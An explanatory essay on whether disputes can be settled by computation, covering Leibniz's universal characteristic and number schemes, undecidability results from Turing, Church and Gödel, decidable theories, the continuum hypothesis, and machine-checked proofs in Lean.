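# Can disagreements be settled by computation? From Leibniz's calculus to AI debate

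## What did Leibniz mean by "let us calculate"?

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) was a German philosopher, mathematician and jurist, best known as one of the two inventors of the infinitesimal calculus. From his student years onward, he worked on a plan to end disputes by calculation. He wanted to create an artificial language, which he called the universal characteristic, after "character" in the sense of a written sign. The symbol for each concept would show the simpler concepts that make it up, so people could reason by manipulating symbols under fixed rules, as they do in arithmetic. Two people who disagreed would write out their disagreement in this language and calculate the answer.

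Nobody ever built Leibniz's language, but people have long pursued the idea that a mechanical procedure could help resolve disagreements. Logicians looked for algorithms that would answer every mathematical question. Programmers wrote software that checks proofs. Others tried to compute with evidence, statutes and ordinary arguments. One of the latest attempts is a proposal for supervising artificial intelligence, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge weaker than either.

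To "settle" a dispute can mean to find the correct answer, to bring the parties to agree, or to end the dispute with a binding verdict. One can easily happen without the others. A court can close a case with a wrong judgment that the loser never accepts, and two people can agree on something false. Leibniz hoped calculation would produce both the correct answer and agreement, and he expected that where it worked, judges would have little left to do.

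### A test on paper

In *The True Method*, a short French manuscript probably from 1677, Leibniz asks why mathematicians have avoided error when people in other fields have not. He answers that mathematics carries its own test. If someone shows him a false theorem, he can expose the error by calculation, using only ink and paper, without studying or even seeing the proof.

One of his examples is the claim that 1,677 times 365 equals 612,105. People would check this on paper rather than by laying out 365 piles of stones and counting them. One quick method is casting out nines, which means adding up the digits of each number and repeating until a single digit remains. That turns 1,677 into 3 and 365 into 5. Three times five is 15, which reduces to 6, and 612,105 also reduces to 6, as it must if the product is right. The check is quick but incomplete, since the wrong answer 612,150 has the same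 digits and would also pass, so being certain requires multiplying again.

His other example is a claim to have squared the circle exactly. Refuting it by measuring a physical circle with a thread would require an enormous circle drawn with extraordinary precision. On paper, one can compare the claim with the value of pi that Ludolph van Ceulen had already calculated.

In both cases the test is done on symbols, not on the things they stand for. Leibniz thought other subjects had so many conflicting opinions because they lacked such a test. Experiments in physics are difficult and expensive, and in metaphysics they are impossible unless God performs a miracle. But if symbols could express all thoughts as exactly as numerals express numbers, the test on paper would extend to law, medicine, morals and metaphysics, as far as they depend on reasoning. Leibniz would then say "Let us calculate,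 sir" to anyone who doubted a conclusion, and the two would take up pen and ink.

In this proposal, Leibniz promises that the right symbols would make answers straightforward to discover and would also let people check them. He observes at the start of the manuscript that few people can discover a proof but everyone can judge one, since an argument that failed to convince careful readers would not deserve the name. Agreement requires only checking, so the parties could still reach it if discovery stayed hard, as long as each could repeat the calculation or apply a test like casting out nines. But both would also have to accept the symbols as a fair rendering of what they were arguing about.

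In *Leibniz's two-pronged dialectic*, Dascal quotes an early text on the "judge of controversies" in which Leibniz wrote that the judge should not decide anything that is evidently demonstrable. If people count everything diligently and leave nothing out, the conclusion is plain to all of them, so they don't need a ruling.

Leibniz's forerunners included Ramon Llull, a medieval Majorcan thinker who practised an "art of combinations" on basic concepts, and Thomas Hobbes, whom the young Leibniz admired and who gave his logic the title "Computation". *The Universal Characteristic* (Couturat, 2012), a chapter first published in French in 1901, cites a letter in which Leibniz complained that Llull had not seen very deeply into the art.

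Couturat also explains how the plan differed from the many universal languages that other seventeenth-century scholars proposed, which gave each concept a label. John Wilkins, an English bishop and a founder of the Royal Society, had sorted concepts into forty classes and given each class a sign. Leibniz compared such signs to chemists' symbols, which name substances but can't be used for reasoning. He wanted signs like those of algebra, which people can manipulate to work through an argument. When his friend Tschirnhaus objected that new notation only makes a science harder, Leibniz replied that one could have made the same objection to replacing Roman numerals with Arabic ones.

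### Concepts as numbers

In the spring of 1679 Leibniz tried using numbers as the symbols. Glashoff, in *On Leibniz' Characteristic Numbers*, counts nine manuscripts from these months, containing three successive schemes. The basic idea is that a concept made up of two others gets the product of their numbers. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "man", traditionally defined as a rational animal, is 2 × 3 = 6.

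A statement of the form "all S are P" is then true when the number of P divides the number of S. "All men are animals" is true because the number of "animal", 2, divides the number of "man", 6. Division stands for containment, because the concept of man has the concept of animal among its parts. Inference needs no extra rule. Suppose "Greek" is 30, which is "man" with a further factor of 5. Since 6 divides 30 and 2 divides 6, 2 divides 30, which is the arithmetical form of "all Greeks are men, all men are animals, so all Greeks are animals".

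Leibniz's method first ran into trouble with statements containing "some". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz*, he at first supposed that "some S is P" is true when either term's number divides the other's. The animal example breaks this rule. Neither 2 nor 3 divides the other, so the rule makes "some rational beings are animals" false and its denial, "no rational being is an animal", true, even though men are both rational and animals.

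Glashoff finds a different link in the second scheme, where "some S is P" is true if some concept falls under both S and P. That fixes the example, because 6 is a multiple of both 2 and 3. But any two numbers have a common multiple, so every statement of the form "some S is P" is true and every statement of the form "no S is P" is false, including "no man is a stone".

The difficulty lies in what a single number can record. A product of factors lists what a concept contains and has no place for what it excludes. In his third scheme Leibniz therefore gave every concept two numbers with no common factor. He wrote "pious", for instance, as +10 −3, where the signs are labels and do not mean subtraction. A natural way to read the pair is that one number holds the ingredients of the concept and the other holds what the concept rules out. Leibniz may not have got there by that route; Weiss (2026),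 in *The Best of All Possible Leibnizian Completeness Theorems*, thinks he adopted the pairs ad hoc, after finding faults in his earlier handling of "some". The rules are these:

- "All S are P" is true when the plus number of P divides the plus number of S, and the minus number of P divides the minus number of S.
- "No S is P" is true when the plus number of either concept shares a factor with the minus number of the other.
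- "Some S is P" is true whenever "no S is P" is false, and "some S is not P" is true whenever "all S are P" is false.

For example, suppose "pious" is still +10 −3, and we add two concepts, "saint" at +20 −9 and "wicked" at +14 −5. All saints are pious, because 10 divides 20 and 3 divides 9. No pious person is wicked, because 10 and 5 share the factor 5. The rules also give the expected conclusion that no saint is wicked, because 20 and 5 share the factor 5. The same conclusion follows from any numbers that satisfy the two premises. Here, every factor of 10 is also a factor of 20, and every factor of 3 is also a factor of 9, so any concept that excludes the pious must also exclude saints.

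Couturat thought the system faulty, and that view lasted for decades. Glashoff credits the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz with showing in 1951 that the third scheme reproduces Aristotle's theory of the syllogism, the two-premise argument with three terms. Weiss has now sharpened the result by showing that, of the 256 forms such arguments can take, exactly the 24 that are valid in traditional logic are valid in Leibniz's arithmetic. Weiss also proves that the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6 are enough. With those four numbers each term has only nine permissible pairs, so three terms allow 729 combinations. A syllogism is valid if none of these combinations makes its premises true and its conclusion false, which a person could check by hand.

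For this small field, Leibniz had what logicians now call a decision procedure, an algorithm that answers every question of a given kind correctly in finite time. (How far such procedures can reach became clear only in the twentieth century.) But it determines only whether a conclusion follows from its premises, so an argument with absurd premises can pass. To learn whether a statement is true, one needs the true numbers of its concepts, and the project stalled at finding them.

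Glashoff points out that Leibniz never took up the problem of how to assign numbers to concepts, beyond a few tiny examples. Weiss notes that Leibniz believed the true numbers existed but were very hard to find. To find them, he would have needed a list of the simple concepts that make up all the rest, which he called the alphabet of human thoughts. He collected many definitions as raw material, but according to Dascal he did not analyze them systematically enough to arrive at such a list. He also found no way to give numbers to negative concepts such as "not-man", which is a separate problem from negative statements. He dropped the number schemes after the last of the nine manuscripts without giving a reason, though Glashoff suspects it was because he could not give numbers to negative concepts.

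René Descartes had seen the larger obstacle fifty years earlier. In a 1629 letter, which Couturat discusses in a companion chapter, *The Universal Language* (2012), Descartes approved in principle of a language built on simple concepts but judged it unrealizable in practice, partly because it "depends on the true philosophy". One would have to know what the simple concepts are, which is much of what philosophers are trying to find out. Leibniz kept a copy of the letter and added a reply, saying that the language depends on the true philosophy but not on its completion. It could start from first principles and improve along with the sciences that used it.

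That is a fair answer for a science, where people can work with provisional definitions and revise them later, but a weaker one for a dispute. Assigning 6 to "man" already assumes that man is a rational animal. Someone who denies that men are rational can accept that 6 is divisible by 3 and still reject 6 as the number for "man". The result of the calculation depends on the definitions, and people who disagree about a subject often disagree about its definitions first.

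### The conditions he attached

People who quote the slogan usually leave out some of Leibniz's conditions. In *The True Method*, he writes that he always adds the qualification that calculation gives what reasoning can establish from the information available. Some experience has to come first. The method would then derive everything that follows from that experience and show which further experiments could clear up the remaining doubts. In politics and medicine, where the facts often run short, it would still identify the most probable conclusion, though the manuscript gives no rule for computing that probability.

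Dascal points to similar provisos in other texts. In one, Leibniz promises only to end the part of a controversy "that can be determined from the data", and he sets aside questions of agreement about words. In 1686 he excluded the mysteries of revealed religion, on the ground that nobody can analyse the terms completely. The exclusion of words matters most for the method's prospects. If the parties must agree on what their terms mean before they calculate, much of the dispute may already be over by then, or they may never start calculating.

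### Demonstrating the next king of Poland

Dascal knows of no case in which Leibniz applied his calculus to an actual controversy. The closest thing is a book Leibniz wrote at twenty-two, about ten years before the number schemes. It used chains of Latin syllogisms where he would later have wanted symbols. Voisé describes the book in *Leibniz's Model of Political Thinking* (1967).

King John Casimir of Poland abdicated in 1668, and the Polish nobility had to elect a successor. The candidates included Charles of Lorraine, the French Prince of Condé, a Russian, and Philip Wilhelm, Duke of Neuburg. Many nobles wanted a "Piast", meaning a Polish aristocrat. Leibniz's patron, Baron von Boineburg, backed Philip Wilhelm and prompted Leibniz to write in the duke's support. Over the winter of 1668–69 Leibniz wrote some 350 pages, posing as a Lithuanian under the name Georgius Ulicovius Lithuanus.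 Its title described the work as a specimen of political demonstrations. In the foreword he complained that people had exact proofs about the motion of a clock but only declamations about the welfare of nations.

The book has sixty numbered propositions and four final conclusions. Leibniz argued each proposition through a chain of syllogisms, in which the conclusion of one step serves as a premise of the next, and illustrated it with historical examples. In one of the shorter chains, he tries to prove that everything shameful is dangerous. Whatever is shameful reduces a person's honour, which is other people's opinion of that person's power. People think it easier to injure someone whose power they rate lower. They find what seems easier less troublesome, so they do it more willingly. A person who would willingly injure us is dangerous, and therefore everything shameful is dangerous.

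Another chain carries more political weight. It is meant to show that the good of the Polish state coincides with the good of its nobility:

1. The votes in the Diet, the Polish parliament, are by law in the nobility's power, and therefore so is the Diet.
2. The Diet represents the state, so the state too is by law in the nobility's power.
3. The rights of a state pass to whoever has lawful power over it, and those rights include the state's legal personality.
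4. So the legal person of the state has passed into that of the nobility.
5. Where two parties are one person, their good is the same.

Voisé wrote the syllogisms out in full and found that the fourth step doesn't follow from the third without a premise Leibniz left unstated. The premise is that if someone's legal person is in your power, the two of you are one person. Voisé calls this "at least dubious", which understates the problem. A guardian has lawful power over a child's affairs, but it doesn't follow that whatever is good for the guardian is good for the child.

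From propositions like these, Leibniz concluded that the Poles should elect Philip Wilhelm rather than the Russian, the Frenchman, or a Piast. The printer in Königsberg was late, and by the time the book came out the nobles had elected a Piast, Michał Korybut Wiśniowiecki.

The electors' vote is no evidence about whether such a demonstration can persuade, because they did not read this one and then reject it. The outcome also does not show that Philip Wilhelm was the wrong choice. The election ended the dispute with a binding verdict, though no one had found the correct answer or brought the factions to agree. Leibniz also lacked the symbols he later hoped to rely on, so the book did not test the universal characteristic.

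The text itself is better evidence, because Leibniz knew whom he had to recommend before he wrote it. Voisé leaves open whether he already believed in the candidate or let others persuade him, but either way he started with the conclusion and looked for premises that would support it. The deductive form doesn't prevent this. A different client could have commissioned sixty propositions in favour of Lorraine, with each step just as tidy. Calculation would reveal errors in how an advocate reasons from his premises, but it would not stop him from choosing premises to suit his conclusion.

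The form did, however, make the argument easier to criticize. Voisé could find the missing premise because Leibniz had numbered his steps and claimed that each followed from the ones before. In a speech on the same theme, the gap might well have gone unnoticed. This fits what Leibniz later said about checking, in that a reader who could never have composed the treatise can still identify the bad step. But once the missing premise has been stated, the parties have to decide whether to believe it, and the syllogism doesn't help them decide.

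### Weighing reasons

Between 1669 and 1671, around the time of the Polish treatise or shortly after, Leibniz also compared resolving disputes to weighing things on a pair of scales. He wrote that a "balance of reasons" that precisely weighed the arguments for and against a case would give people an art more valuable than making gold. Dascal, in *The Balance of Reason*, translates a long passage in which Leibniz develops the comparison. Propositions are the weights, and one must test each of them before putting it on the scale. One must include everything that bears on the question, and must not count the same consideration twice because it is worded differently. If one premise is weaker than the other, the conclusion can be no stronger than that premise.

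In later writings Leibniz used the image for arguments that fall short of demonstration. He said such reasons incline without necessitating, meaning that they favour a conclusion but leave it open to revision. He repeated the common saying that one should weigh reasons and not count them, and added that "no one has yet devised the scales". He thought lawyers had come closest, with their rules about presumption and the burden of proof, which determine what a court should assume until somebody shows otherwise.

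Dascal uses these passages to build a general interpretation that distinguishes a "hard" rationality, which is modeled on deduction and aims at certainty, from a "soft" one, which weighs reasons about uncertain and imprecise matters. Leibniz is famous for the hard kind, but Dascal argues that he also developed the soft kind throughout his life, and that it cannot be reduced to the hard kind because most reasons have no exact weight independent of context. On this reading, calculation is one of two ways to handle disputes, and the other is more useful for most of them. Leibniz himself remarked that people conducting a disputation in full logical form might spend several days on a single syllogism.

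The best example supporting Dascal's view is a procedure Leibniz proposed to help reunite the Protestant and Catholic churches. He described it in a 1680 text reporting a conversation with Duke Johann Friedrich of Hanover. A moderator would write up a religious controversy, setting out every relevant argument on both sides so fairly that no reader could tell which side he favoured. He would leave the judgment to readers of common sense, without ruling on the question or trying to reconcile the parties. Leibniz later tried something similar in his *Examination of the Christian Religion*, writing as if he had just arrived from a new world and belonged to no sect. He conceded so many points to each side that Catholic theologians who later discovered the text wondered whether Leibniz, a Lutheran, had secretly converted.

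Several Leibniz scholars have disputed Dascal's reading. Dascal responds most directly to Heinrich Schepers, an editor of Leibniz's philosophical manuscripts. According to Dascal, Schepers holds that Leibniz recognized only one rationality, the hard or "radical" one, and seems to have had a second only because he used the first in different contexts. On this view, people weigh reasons when their information is incomplete, and a better calculus would replace that weighing.

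Some of the evidence favours Schepers, including some that Dascal supplies. In the early text on the balance, Leibniz compares the errors of judges to errors of calculation and writes of rigorously quantifying the arguments on each side. Dascal grants that this text is still full of the calculating model. In a letter of 1678 to Princess Elisabeth of the Palatinate, Leibniz said that his characteristic would also give degrees of probability, so that reasoning in probable matters would take no more skill than algebra. He evidently expected to calculate the weights one day.

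The moderator's role is harder to reduce to a single reasoner's calculation. He must decide which arguments are relevant and state each in a form its own side would accept, and he can't do either by estimating probabilities. Leibniz left these tasks to human skill, and offered rules for doing them fairly rather than an algorithm.

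## Can a procedure decide every precisely stated question?

Leibniz's number scheme of 1679 could test syllogisms, but syllogisms can't express much of mathematics. "For every number there is a larger one" relates two numbers, and no statement of the form "all S are P" captures that relation. In 1879 the German mathematician Gottlob Frege published a notation that could express such statements. It combines symbols for properties and relations with connectives such as "not" and "if", and with quantifiers, the phrases "for every x" and "there is an x". Frege also gave fixed rules of inference, so a reader could check a proof by looking only at the shapes of the formulas. Later logicians isolated the part of his system in which quantifiers range over objects but not over properties, and called it first-order logic.

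This language does not need Leibniz's alphabet of human thoughts. A letter such as F can stand for any property, and mathematicians fix what their terms mean by stating axioms. Nobody has to find the true definition of "point" before doing geometry. People still have to accept the axioms, so Descartes's objection still partly applies. But once they do, whether a statement follows from the axioms is a precise question.

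### Hilbert's decision problem

In a 1928 textbook, the mathematician David Hilbert and his student Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would answer all such questions. It would determine, in finitely many operations, whether any given first-order statement is valid. A statement is valid if it is true whatever objects it is about and whatever its property and relation symbols mean. For example, "For every x, x is F or x is not F" is valid, but "Everything is F" is not, since F could mean "is red". Logicians still call this problem by its German name, the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem.

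A test for validity would also be a test for theorems, because a conclusion follows from a finite list of axioms exactly when the statement "if the axioms hold, then so does the conclusion" is valid.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* recounts that Hilbert's circle expected a great deal from a solution to the decision problem. Heinrich Behmann called it a "philosophers' stone" in 1921 and imagined delegating proofs to "mathematical laborers". Moses Schönfinkel, who praised Leibniz's "bold conjectures", described the decision problem as the problem of "solving all problems", including those outside mathematics. The English mathematician G. H. Hardy did not expect any set of rules to solve every mathematical problem, and he thought this very fortunate because such rules would put an end to mathematicians' work. John von Neumann also doubted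 that a general method existed, but admitted that he had no clue how to prove that there was none.

Logicians already had procedures for restricted kinds of statement. Leopold Löwenheim's method, for example, handles statements that mention properties but not relations, which is enough for all of Leibniz's syllogisms. But nobody had a method for all of first-order logic.

### The halting argument

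Proving that no such procedure exists requires a definition of a procedure. Alan Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, started from a person calculating on squared paper, who can take in only a few symbols at a glance and has finitely many states of mind. At each step, the symbols in view and the current state of mind determine what to write, where to look next and which state to enter. Turing described an abstract machine that does the same on a paper tape, and argued that it could carry out any calculation a person can do by rule. He conceded that arguments for this claim must ultimately appeal to intuition, but he could prove that his definition was equivalent to a very different one by the American logician Alonzo Church.

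A machine's instructions can themselves be coded as a number, so one machine can take another as its input. This makes it possible to ask for a program that predicts what other programs will do. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out the usual modern argument that one such predictor cannot exist:

1. Suppose there is a program H which, given any program and any input, correctly reports whether that program would eventually halt or would run forever.
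2. Use H to build another program, Q. Given the text of a program p, Q first uses H to find out whether p would halt when given its own text as input. If the report is "halts", Q goes into an endless loop. If the report is "runs forever", Q halts at once.
3. Now run Q on its own text. If Q halts, then H reported that Q runs forever on this input. If Q runs forever, then H reported that it halts.
4. Either way H was wrong, which contradicts the first step. So there is no such program.

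Running the program can show that it halts, but not that it runs forever, because a program that is still running after a year might halt the next day.

As Hamkins and Nenu point out, this argument does not appear in Turing's paper, which does not even contain the word "halt". Stephen Kleene gave the argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Turing proved instead that no procedure can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print the symbol 0. The difference is small, because one can alter any program to print a special symbol just before it halts and at no other time.

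### From machines to logic

Turing then showed that a solution to Hilbert's problem would make it possible to build the predictor he had proved impossible. For each machine M, he wrote a first-order formula with relation symbols for facts such as "at step x, square y holds the symbol 0" and "at step x, the machine is in state q". The formula means that if the tape starts blank and every step follows M's instructions, then at some step a 0 appears on the tape.

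If M prints a 0, one can prove the formula by deriving a description of each step from the one before, until the 0 appears. Conversely, a provable formula is true under every interpretation of its symbols, including the one Turing intended, so if the formula is provable, M prints a 0. A procedure that determined which formulas are provable would therefore also determine which machines print 0. Since no procedure can do that, none can determine which formulas are provable.

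Turing wrote about provable formulas and Hilbert about valid ones, but these are the same formulas. Kurt Gödel had shown in his 1929 dissertation that every valid formula of first-order logic has a proof.

Church had submitted the same negative answer six weeks before Turing. In *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), he took a system containing some arithmetic that he could show has no decision procedure. He combined its extra axioms into a single formula and rewrote each statement as "if this formula holds, then the statement holds." This turned every question about the system into a question of pure logic, so a procedure for deciding logic would have decided the system too.

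### What Gödel's theorem requires

If a set of axioms proves or refutes every statement in its language, a machine can decide any statement by generating all the proofs one after another until it proves the statement or its negation. Turing remarked that such axioms would have solved Hilbert's problem immediately. Gödel had ruled out this approach five years earlier, in 1931, by proving that no such axioms are available for arithmetic.

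The exact statement of his first incompleteness theorem, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives, concerns any formal system F that meets these conditions:

- F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation.
- An algorithm can tell which statements are axioms of F.
- F contains a certain amount of arithmetic. Robinson arithmetic, which has seven basic axioms about zero, successor, addition and multiplication, is enough.

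There is then a sentence in the language of F that F can neither prove nor refute.

Gödel constructed the sentence by coding formulas and proofs as numbers, so that statements about proofs become statements of arithmetic. F proves that this sentence, G, is equivalent to "no number codes a proof of G in F". If F proved G, some number would code that proof. F could verify this by calculation, so it would also prove that G is false and would be inconsistent. If a consistent F refuted G, it would prove that a proof of G exists when there is none. Gödel excluded this case by assuming slightly more than consistency, and in 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a modified sentence for which consistency alone is enough.

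G is unprovable in F, but a stronger system can prove it, such as F with G added as an axiom. The theorem therefore doesn't show that some truths are beyond all proof, although the stronger system has an unprovable sentence of its own. Logicians call a sentence like G "independent" of F. They also call it "undecidable", which is confusing because they use the same word for a class of questions that no single procedure can answer.

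### What a search can still confirm

Church and Turing's result still allows half of what Hilbert hoped for, a procedure that can confirm that any valid statement is valid. Turing described a machine that does this by working through all possible proofs in order until it finds one for the statement. If the statement is invalid, the machine runs forever without showing that it is invalid. Logicians therefore call validity semi-decidable.

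A systematic search for counterexamples can sometimes show that a statement is invalid, but it can also go on forever, even when a counterexample exists. Suppose nothing is below itself, and whenever a is below b and b is below c, a is below c. It doesn't follow that something has nothing above it, because the whole numbers meet both conditions and every number has a larger one above it. But any finite collection that meets the conditions must contain something with nothing above it, so a program that tries one finite collection after another will never find a counterexample. A person quickly sees that the whole numbers are one, but no fixed set of such insights will cover every case.

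This makes disputes over what follows from a set of axioms lopsided. Someone who correctly claims that a conclusion follows can in principle produce a proof for the other person to check, but someone who correctly denies it may never be able to show that it doesn't follow.

### Decidable theories, and what they cost

Some subjects escape these limits because their languages can express less. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger, a student of Alfred Tarski in Warsaw, published a decision procedure for statements about whole numbers that use addition and order but do not multiply one variable by another. *Three views on Presburger arithmetic* (Chistikov 2026) gives the example that every number is either even or odd. The language can also express less obvious statements, such as that 7 is the largest amount one cannot pay exactly with coins worth 3 and 5. Presburger's procedure can check such a statement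 for any given coin values.

Haase's *A Survival Guide to Presburger Arithmetic* explains how Presburger's method removes quantified variables one at a time. For example, the claim "there is a whole number z such that 3z is greater than x and less than y" means that some multiple of 3 lies strictly between x and y. The first multiple of 3 above x must be x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3, so one can restate the claim without z by saying that one of those three numbers is divisible by 3 and less than y. If a statement begins "for every z", one first rewrites it as "there is no z for which this fails" and then applies the same step. When no variables remain, only claims such as "4 is less than 7" or "3 divides 9" are left, and anyone can check those.

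Tarski found a decision procedure for the algebra of real numbers, which allows multiplication as well as addition, and for elementary geometry. His method also removes variables, turning "There is a real x with x² + bx + c = 0", for example, into "b² is at least 4c". The real numbers are easier than the whole numbers here because this language can't single out the whole numbers among the reals, as Gödel's construction would require. War prevented the planned 1939 publication of Tarski's work, and the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, revived it in 1948. According to the University of California Press's description of *A Decision Method for Elementary Algebra and Geometry*, part of the attraction was the prospect of building a machine to run the method.

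A procedure that always finishes may still take far too long. Fischer and Rabin (1974), in *Super-exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic*, proved that no improvement in technique can avoid this for all sentences of Presburger arithmetic. There is a fixed positive constant c such that, for every sufficiently large n, any procedure needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some sentence of length n. Raising cn by one squares this bound. The bound is about four billion steps when cn is 5, which a computer can manage, but when cn is 10 it is a 309-digit number, far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

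Haase notes that these worst cases depend on sentences that switch between "for every" and "there is" without limit, which people seldom need. Engineers who verify software use Presburger arithmetic regularly, mostly in simpler forms. Computer scientists have since sorted decidable problems into classes by how much time and memory they require. One of these classes, PSPACE, reappears in the theory of AI debate.

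The bound applies to the length of the shortest proofs as well as to the running time, for any complete set of axioms that people can easily recognise as axioms. The limit on proof length bears more directly on Leibniz's plan, because he counted on everyone being able to judge a proof. For some true statements about addition, even the shortest proof is too long for anybody to write down or read.

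### Open problems are single questions

For any single yes-or-no question with a correct answer, some procedure gives that answer. It is either the program that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no", and the difficulty is knowing which. People sometimes conclude from Turing's and Gödel's work that certain famous problems must be unanswerable, but this confuses a class of questions with its members. Turing wrote that one might be able to answer any given number of questions from his undecidable class, but that going further would eventually require "an essentially new method".

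The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a good example. It implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given point can stray from a standard estimate. One can write a program that uses exact arithmetic to search for a violation of this limit and halts if it finds one, so the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the program never halts. A general solution to the halting problem would therefore have settled it. No such solution exists, but on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed its steps the next day.

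None of this conflicts with Turing's theorem. However many open problems AI systems solve, no single program will be guaranteed to answer all of them. But anyone arguing that a particular problem is out of reach needs a reason specific to it.

### The continuum hypothesis

There is such a reason for the continuum hypothesis. Georg Cantor, who founded set theory in the nineteenth century, defined two infinite sets as the same size if their members can be paired one to one with none left over. By this measure, there are more real numbers than whole numbers. The continuum hypothesis is his conjecture that no set has a size between those two.

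The standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, are strong enough for all ordinary mathematics. In the late 1930s Gödel showed that they cannot refute the continuum hypothesis, and in 1963 Paul Cohen showed that they cannot prove it, provided in both cases that the axioms are consistent. So no person or machine can settle the hypothesis from ZFC alone. These results also don't show whether the hypothesis is true. A proof that ZFC cannot refute the Riemann hypothesis would show that the Riemann hypothesis is true, because if it were false, a finite calculation would reveal a counterexample and ZFC could confirm it. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the continuum hypothesis, because no finite calculation could reveal a set larger than the integers but smaller than the real numbers.

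The remaining dispute is about whether to adopt further axioms, and which ones. In his 1947 essay *What Is Cantor's Continuum Problem?*, Gödel argued that sets form a definite reality in which the hypothesis is either true or false. In his view, if the present axioms leave it open, they describe that reality incompletely, and mathematicians should look for better ones. He suspected that the hypothesis was false. He also held that an axiom need not be obvious, because mathematicians could accept it for its consequences, much as physicists accept a theory. But people who share this outlook have not agreed on an answer. W. Hugh Woodin, a leading set theorist, first argued that the hypothesis is false and later came to favour an axiom that makes it true.

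Joel David Hamkins, co-author of the paper on Turing and halting, takes the pluralist view. In *The set-theoretic multiverse* (2011), he argues that there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe, and that the continuum hypothesis (CH) holds in some universes and fails in others. Set theorists know in detail how to move from a universe where it holds to one where it fails, and back, which he compares to flicking a light switch. He considers this knowledge the correct answer to the question, and therefore says "it is incorrect to describe the CH as an open problem".

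Hamkins also argues against waiting for a new axiom. In what he calls the "dream solution," mathematicians would find a principle that everyone considers obviously true and then derive the hypothesis or its negation from it. He thinks this has become impossible. Set theorists have worked for decades in universes where the hypothesis holds and in universes where it fails, so a principle that ruled out either kind would seem to them to contradict their experience.

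Something like this happened to a proposal that Chris Freiling published in 1986. He imagined assigning each real number a set of real numbers that could be arranged in an endless list, then throwing two darts at the number line. Such a set is so sparse that the second dart will almost certainly miss the set assigned to the number the first dart hit, and by symmetry the first will miss the set assigned to the second. Freiling concluded that, however the sets are assigned, there must be two numbers that lie outside each other's sets. This plausible-sounding claim is equivalent to the falsity of the continuum hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the real numbers can be ordered so that each one's predecessors fit in such a list. If each number's set consists of its predecessors, the earlier of any two numbers always belongs to the later one's set. Many mathematicians rejected the intuition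 about darts because they already knew of sets for which ordinary reasoning about probability fails.

The philosopher Peter Koellner has objected, according to *Hierarchical Multiverse of Sets* (2023), that set theorists never had the dream Hamkins describes. The objection is serious if Gödel was right about how axioms gain acceptance, because the case for a new axiom could then build up slowly even if nobody found it obvious at first. Hamkins later challenged that idea too, in *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom* (2024), by imagining a different history of calculus in which mathematicians came to regard the hypothesis as indispensable. A defender of Gödel's view can reply that history explains what people believe about sets but has no bearing on which beliefs are true.

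## Do machine-checked proofs end disputes among mathematicians?

Set theorists who argue about the continuum hypothesis disagree about which axioms to accept. Most other mathematicians accept the usual axioms, so when they dispute a proof, they disagree about whether its steps follow. Leibniz expected such disputes to end quickly because he thought anyone could judge a proof that someone else had found. But some modern proofs are so long that even experts can't judge them with confidence.

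### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 the astronomer Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74 percent. In 1998 the American mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. It combined about 300 pages of text with about three gigabytes of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees. After four years they reported that they were 99 percent certain the proof was correct, but could not certify it completely and had no energy left to continue. The journal published the proof in 2005.

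That verdict ended the refereeing but left one percent of doubt. Hales had already started a project to write out the whole argument as a formal proof, which a program could check step by step. He and his collaborators finished in August 2014, eleven years after they began, and confirmed that the conjecture was true. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the project took about 20 work-years and that the proof is about 500,000 lines long.

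### What the checker does

People write formal proofs in software called a proof assistant. Hales's team used two older ones, but most mathematicians now prefer Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while working at Microsoft. Leibniz's argument that all Greeks are animals looks like this in Lean, leaving out a line that introduces the three terms:

```
theorem greeks_are_animals
    (h1 : ∀ x, Greek x → Man x)
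    (h2 : ∀ x, Man x → Animal x) :
    ∀ x, Greek x → Animal x :=
  fun x g => h2 x (h1 x g)
```

The symbol ∀ means "for every", and the arrow means "if … then". The lines beginning with h1 and h2 are the premises, and the next line is the conclusion. The last line is the proof. It works because Lean treats a proof of "if A, then B" as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The checker goes through it from the inside out:

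1. Take any x, together with a proof g that x is Greek.
2. The premise h1 accepts such a proof and returns a proof that x is a man.
3. The premise h2 needs a proof that x is a man. Step 2 has supplied one, so h2 returns a proof that x is an animal.
4. The conclusion called for exactly this, so the checker accepts the theorem.

Swapping h1 and h2 in the last line would give h2 a proof that x is Greek instead of the required proof that x is a man, so the checker would reject the theorem.

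In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. Mathematicians rarely write every step themselves. They use search programs to fill in routine steps, and increasingly AI, but the kernel has to check whatever these tools produce. In lecture notes from MIT, everything outside the kernel is called "untrusted search". Nobody needs to know whether a person or a machine found a proof, or whether the finder was honest or competent. This is a large change for mathematicians. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that none of them can personally verify every result they need, so they rely on authors they know and journals they trust.

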